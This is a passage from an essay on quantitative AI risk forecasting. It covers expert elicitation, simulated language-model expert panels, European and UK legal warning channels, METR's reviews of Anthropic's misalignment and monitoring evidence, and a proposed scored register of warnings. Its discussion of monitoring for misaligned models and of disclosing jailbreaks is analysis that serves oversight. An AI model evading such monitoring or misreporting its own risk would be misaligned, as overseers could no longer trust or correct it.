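In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues use IDEA to estimate how much AI helps criminals carry out cyberattacks. They split the risk into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage. They ask experts questions such as "If this is the hardest coding problem an AI can solve, how likely is it that a criminal gang using that AI could write this kind of malware?" and repeat the question for about five levels of difficulty. They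 can then use a new model's test score to update the risk estimate without convening a new panel.

A panel could split the tutor's danger in a similar way, again with invented numbers:

200,000 pupils × 2% who ask for a diet × 10% who get a dangerous plan × 5% who follow it × 25% who then need treatment = 5 children

If five is the right average, ten or more children would need treatment only about 3% of the time, by bad luck. But suppose there is a one-in-three chance that 10% of pupils, not 5%, would follow a dangerous plan. The average would then be ten children, and ten or more cases would occur about 54% of the time:

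(2/3 × 3%) + (1/3 × 54%) = about 20%

Most of the risk comes from uncertainty about how often children follow such plans, so the company could learn a lot by studying that. Murray, Barrett and colleagues handle this kind of uncertainty by using a computer to draw thousands of possible values from the experts' ranges and calculate the result each time.

They also tested whether their expert reviewers would catch bad estimates. They gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. The result is reassuring, but it comes from only one expert, and subtler errors would be harder to notice.

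A risk model like this leaves out any route to harm that nobody thought of. Murray, Barrett and colleagues don't claim their method suits diffuse harms such as job losses, and they expect it to underestimate extreme outcomes. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models asks companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code doesn't define the term and that specialists don't agree on what it means. So a regulator can't yet name an accepted method and require companies to use it.

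Panels also need to know what has gone wrong with similar products. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that compares a new product with 2,034 past incidents and picks out the most relevant ones. An AI judge preferred its choices to those of a simpler system in 86% of comparisons. The tool could help a panel recall past failures, but it can't supply a base rate because it doesn't count similar products that caused no harm.

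### What 272 experts thought of 24 risks

IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and read each other's reasons between rounds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds with 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of the 24 kinds of risk in the AI Risk Repository was to cause harm of different severities over the next five years. They gave estimates for two scenarios, one in which companies and governments carried on as usual and one in which companies and governments took practical steps to reduce the risks.

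The worst level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-wide damage to democracy or privacy. With business as usual, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, including 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition between developers. With the practical steps, it stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. The experts thought that AI users and the public were the most vulnerable, and that developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies were the most responsible for reducing the risks.

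These probabilities are high compared with other forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implied a chance of about 16% that AI would cause any event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a higher probability for one category alone, and for a far higher death toll.

Some of the gap comes from the two studies' methods. Saeri and colleagues reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute reported medians. Saeri and colleagues also defined catastrophe to include damage that can't be counted in deaths or dollars. They describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

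A ranking like this can help a regulator decide which dangers need more staff, but it isn't specific enough for a company deciding whether to release a product. "False information" was among the five most severe risks, but that category covers every AI system, so delaying one chatbot might hardly change it. The categories also overlap, so an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons", and a scorer would have to decide which forecast had come true. To learn about a launch, someone would have to ask the same experts about a named product, a specific harm and a date.

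### Language models on the panel

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and the experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces the people with language models. One model plays five experts with different backgrounds, and a model also mediates by summarizing the arguments between rounds.

Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels' calibration by asking them to predict how well AI agents had done on three sets of hacking tasks. They hid one agent's score and showed the panel the others. The panels that used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed the hidden score by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the test. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The predicted success rates were also well calibrated. When the researchers grouped similar predictions, the predicted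 and actual rates differed by 1.6 to 4.1 points.

The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were much less accurate. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. A company that treated the top of such a range as its worst case would often get a worse result than it had planned for.

Predicting a hidden test score is also much easier than predicting harm from a product. The panels could see how similar agents had scored, but no comparable record exists of children's injuries from talking tutors. The calibration test used a single round, so it didn't show whether discussion makes the models more accurate. In a separate comparison, the simulated panels agreed with human experts on most questions from three earlier studies, and disagreed most about distant projections and open-ended counts. But human experts can be wrong, as the virologists were about the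 laboratory trial, so agreement with them is weak evidence of accuracy.

Five characters played by one model are likely to share its mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the formula used earlier for the fifteen signatures on the Grok letter would give:

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = about 1.2 independent estimates

Who made the reviewing model also matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the report's misalignment assessment. Claude may have found real mistakes, but its review is not an outside opinion.

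For now, language models may be most useful for improving the questions. In a study about ransomware, Lorenz and Fritz traced a consistent gap between the simulated panel and the human one to an ambiguous instruction. When they reworded it and ran the panel again, the estimates became consistent. A company could spend an afternoon using a model to look for such ambiguities, then put the improved question to people.

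### Three legal channels

Outside groups can issue warnings without a company's invitation. The groups that wrote to American officials about Grok had no right to a reply, but some European laws create duties to assess a danger or respond to a complaint.

| | EU AI Act | UK Online Safety Act | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | An official panel of independent scientists | Groups that meet Ofcom's eligibility rules | Nobody files; the platform assesses itself |
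| What starts a duty | An alert permits the Commission to act but doesn't oblige it to | An eligible complaint obliges Ofcom to respond | A plan to add a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on risk |
| Deadline | None in the Act | 30 days to rule on eligibility, then 90 to respond | Before the feature goes live |
| Use so far | The Act doesn't require anyone to publish alerts | Procedure open since 31 December 2025 | Cases against TikTok and X |

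Under the AI Act, the scientific panel can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand information, test the model and, if necessary, restrict or recall it. A children's charity can't send an alert itself, so it would have to persuade the panel to send one. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models only since August 2026.

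Britain's super-complaints are open to more groups. A group must be independent of the companies it complains about and have a record of expertise in online safety. It can complain that a feature of an online service, or a company's conduct, causes significant harm or presents a "material risk" of doing so, even if nobody has been hurt yet. Ofcom will normally consider a complaint about a single company only if the matter is particularly important or affects a very large number of people. It must publish a response but doesn't have to do what the group wants. The procedure is less than a year old, so groups have had little chance to learn which complaints succeed.

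The Digital Services Act requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks. They must do so every year, and again before adding a feature that could change those risks greatly. In April 2024, TikTok released an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case on 22 April because it suspected that TikTok had not first assessed whether the rewards could be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and in August it made a binding promise to withdraw them from the EU. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation of X that covers whether the company assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them.

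The TikTok case shows that regulators can act within days when the law requires a company to have a document ready. But outside groups have no right to see the assessment before launch, and by the time a platform publishes it, millions of people may already be using the feature. None of the three laws requires anyone to give a probability or check later whether a warning was right.

### Outside testers and people who find flaws

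Companies have also set up their own channels. Besides METR, Anthropic uses the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic gives evaluators access because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some information could help criminals, and some is commercially valuable. The evaluators see this unpublished information and publish their conclusions.

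People outside these programmes also find faults. Software companies have long had a routine for this, in which the finder tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the problem and then publishes. Google's Project Zero security team normally allows 90 days.

The routine needs some changes for AI. A trick that gets one chatbot to give dangerous advice often works on its competitors, so the finder may need to tell several companies at once. A fix can also fail in a long conversation or disappear in the next version, so the finder should send a test that the company can repeat on every version, much as PIRG retested the Kumma bear after its maker changed the chatbot. Such a report establishes that a hazard exists. A finder who also expects people to get hurt should separately forecast how many and by when.

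### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In 2026 METR published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. They show how a company can respond to outsiders and how redaction limits what everyone else can learn. They aren't strictly pre-launch warnings, because most of the risks METR examined came from models in use inside the company.

METR had tried out this kind of work in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the danger from AI agents that the four companies use internally. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. In a survey of staff, for example, Anthropic had counted a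 missing answer as a "no". METR published both its original review and a second one reflecting the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what the company changed after the criticism.

The first of the autumn reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October. It was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic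 had the right to block or redact the review but did neither.

Two weeks later METR published a much closer assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This time, METR reported, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether they mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. So METR had better access than in October, but readers could check less of its reasoning.

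According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version of Anthropic's August report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two.

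In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so the filing doesn't settle whether METR was right about the July models.

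British MPs then asked to see more. On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland told the chair of a House of Commons committee that the company could not share the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

Anthropic could reduce the problem by giving the full evidence to a public body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and setting a date to publish it, since details that would help a competitor in 2026 may be of little use by 2029. METR could also attach forecasts to its conclusions. If it gave, say, an 80% chance that progress would still be at least 1.5 times the old rate in June 2027, people could check its judgement even if they never saw the evidence.

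### A proposal for a public register

None of these channels keeps a scored record of warnings, but a public register could. The sample entry below illustrates this proposal, and all its details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Talking tutor, version 1.0 |
| Claim | Children will need medical treatment after following the tutor's diet advice |
| Condition | The company releases version 1.0 with the diet filter that the charity tested |
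| Probability | 60%, from a children's charity |
| Resolution criterion | A survey of children's clinics finds at least ten cases within a year of release, each with a saved transcript |
| Date | Filed 1 June 2027; released 1 September 2027; deadline 31 August 2028 |
| Company's reply | 28 June 2027: will release as planned; puts the probability at 5% |
| Outcome | Yes: the survey found twelve cases |
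| Score | Charity: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16; company: (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90 |

The charity did much better than the company here. If the survey had found only four cases, the charity would have scored 0.36 and the company 0.0025. Under a four-part verdict, the charity would still have received credit for naming the right kind of harm, but lost marks on size. We can learn little about who forecasts better from one entry, but might learn a lot from fifty. Hemming and colleagues report that past performance on similar questions can identify the most valuable experts, who are otherwise hard to pick out in advance.

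The company should reply within 30 days, or before the launch if that is sooner. It should give its own estimate of the probability of the harm and say whether it will release the product as planned, change it or delay the release. xAI had privately rated the danger of sexualised deepfakes as "low". If it had published a probability, outsiders could have disputed its rating before the harm occurred and scored it afterwards.

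If the tutor's maker improves the filter, the original forecast becomes void and the charity can file a new one for the improved version. The entry should keep the charity's test results from before and after the change.

Someone also has to pay for the survey of clinics. If nobody does the search that the criterion requires, the people who keep the register should mark the entry "unresolved" rather than count it as a false alarm.

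A regulator or a university could run the register. The companies and the campaigners should not, because they would be judging their own accuracy. Whoever runs it should also list launches that drew no warnings, because otherwise the register would leave out any harm from a product nobody had warned about.

### Secrets and lawsuits

The register could accept sealed entries about unreleased products, which companies will say they can't discuss in public and contracted testers may not be free to mention. The tester would write the warning, add a long random number and run the text through a standard program that produces a short code called a hash. Changing one letter would produce a different code, and nobody could work backwards from the code to the text. The register would publish the code immediately and the warning, with its random number, on launch day. Anyone could then run the same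 program to confirm that the tester hadn't rewritten the warning.

A tester could cheat by sealing two warnings, one predicting harm and one predicting none, and later revealing only the correct one. The register should therefore publish how many entries each person has sealed and open all of them on the agreed date. Testers' contracts would also have to permit sealed warnings, and a regulator may need to require that they do.

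A company's reply to the register could also be used against it in court. If the company puts the risk of harm at 5% in June and children fall ill in the autumn, their parents' lawyers will quote the number as proof that it knew of the danger. The safest legal advice would therefore be to say nothing. A law could prevent courts from treating a reply as an admission of fault, while still allowing the company's tests and emails as evidence. Complete immunity would go too far, because it would also protect a company that knew children were likely to be hurt and did nothing.

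Outside groups also face legal risks. Elon Musk's company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research on the platform, and even a group that wins such a case can spend heavily on it. Legal protection for good-faith warnings would help small groups most, since they can least afford a lawyer.

### Saving time and discouraging tricks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues found that a full risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. A charity with three employees can't do that for every new product, so it should be able to send the register a paragraph in its own words and one probability. The register's staff would then draft the criterion and ask the charity to approve it. Full panels of paid experts would assess only products that could do severe or widespread damage. Staff should choose those products by the possible harm, not by how well the warning is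 written, because the groups closest to the people at risk may have the least practice at filling in forms.

Some people will try to improve their scores without improving their forecasts. Exaggeration won't help. If a group believes the probability is p but states q, its expected Brier score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part, p(1 − p), is the same whatever the group says. The first part is zero only when q equals p, so the group gets the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting what it believes. A group that believes 30% can expect a score of 0.21 if it says 30%, and 0.46 if it says 80% to attract attention. It may still prefer the attention, so journalists would need to check the register as well as the press release.

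Adding easy questions is a more effective way to game the average. Suppose a group makes ten difficult forecasts with an average score of 0.25, then adds 90 trivial ones, such as a 1% chance that a spreadsheet assistant will kill someone within a week. If none of the 90 events happens, the group's overall average falls to about 0.025, although its forecasting has not improved. The register should compare each forecast's score with the score for simply stating the base rate, so that the 90 easy forecasts earn almost no credit.

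A company could also cheat, for example by renaming its product "version 1.1" the day before launch and claiming that every warning about version 1.0 was void. To prevent this, the people running the register, rather than the company, should decide whether a change was large enough to matter and publish their reasons.

### Warnings that do not fit a number

Hemming and colleagues reserve structured elicitation for questions of fact, not value judgements. A register of warnings that did the same would leave out some of the most important things outsiders have to say. For example, a parents' group might warn that children have nowhere private to learn if an AI tutor remembers every mistake they make. A survey of clinics couldn't show whether the group is right, but the company could still respond by letting children erase the tutor's memory.

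The register should therefore publish such objections without a score, and the company should have to answer them by the same deadline. Officials shouldn't treat the missing number as a sign of a weak argument. Forcing a number onto every objection would also be a mistake. The parents' group could predict how many children will stop asking questions in class, and a researcher could check that. But the group should decide whether the prediction captures what it meant, because a company might get children asking questions again while the tutor still remembered everything they said.
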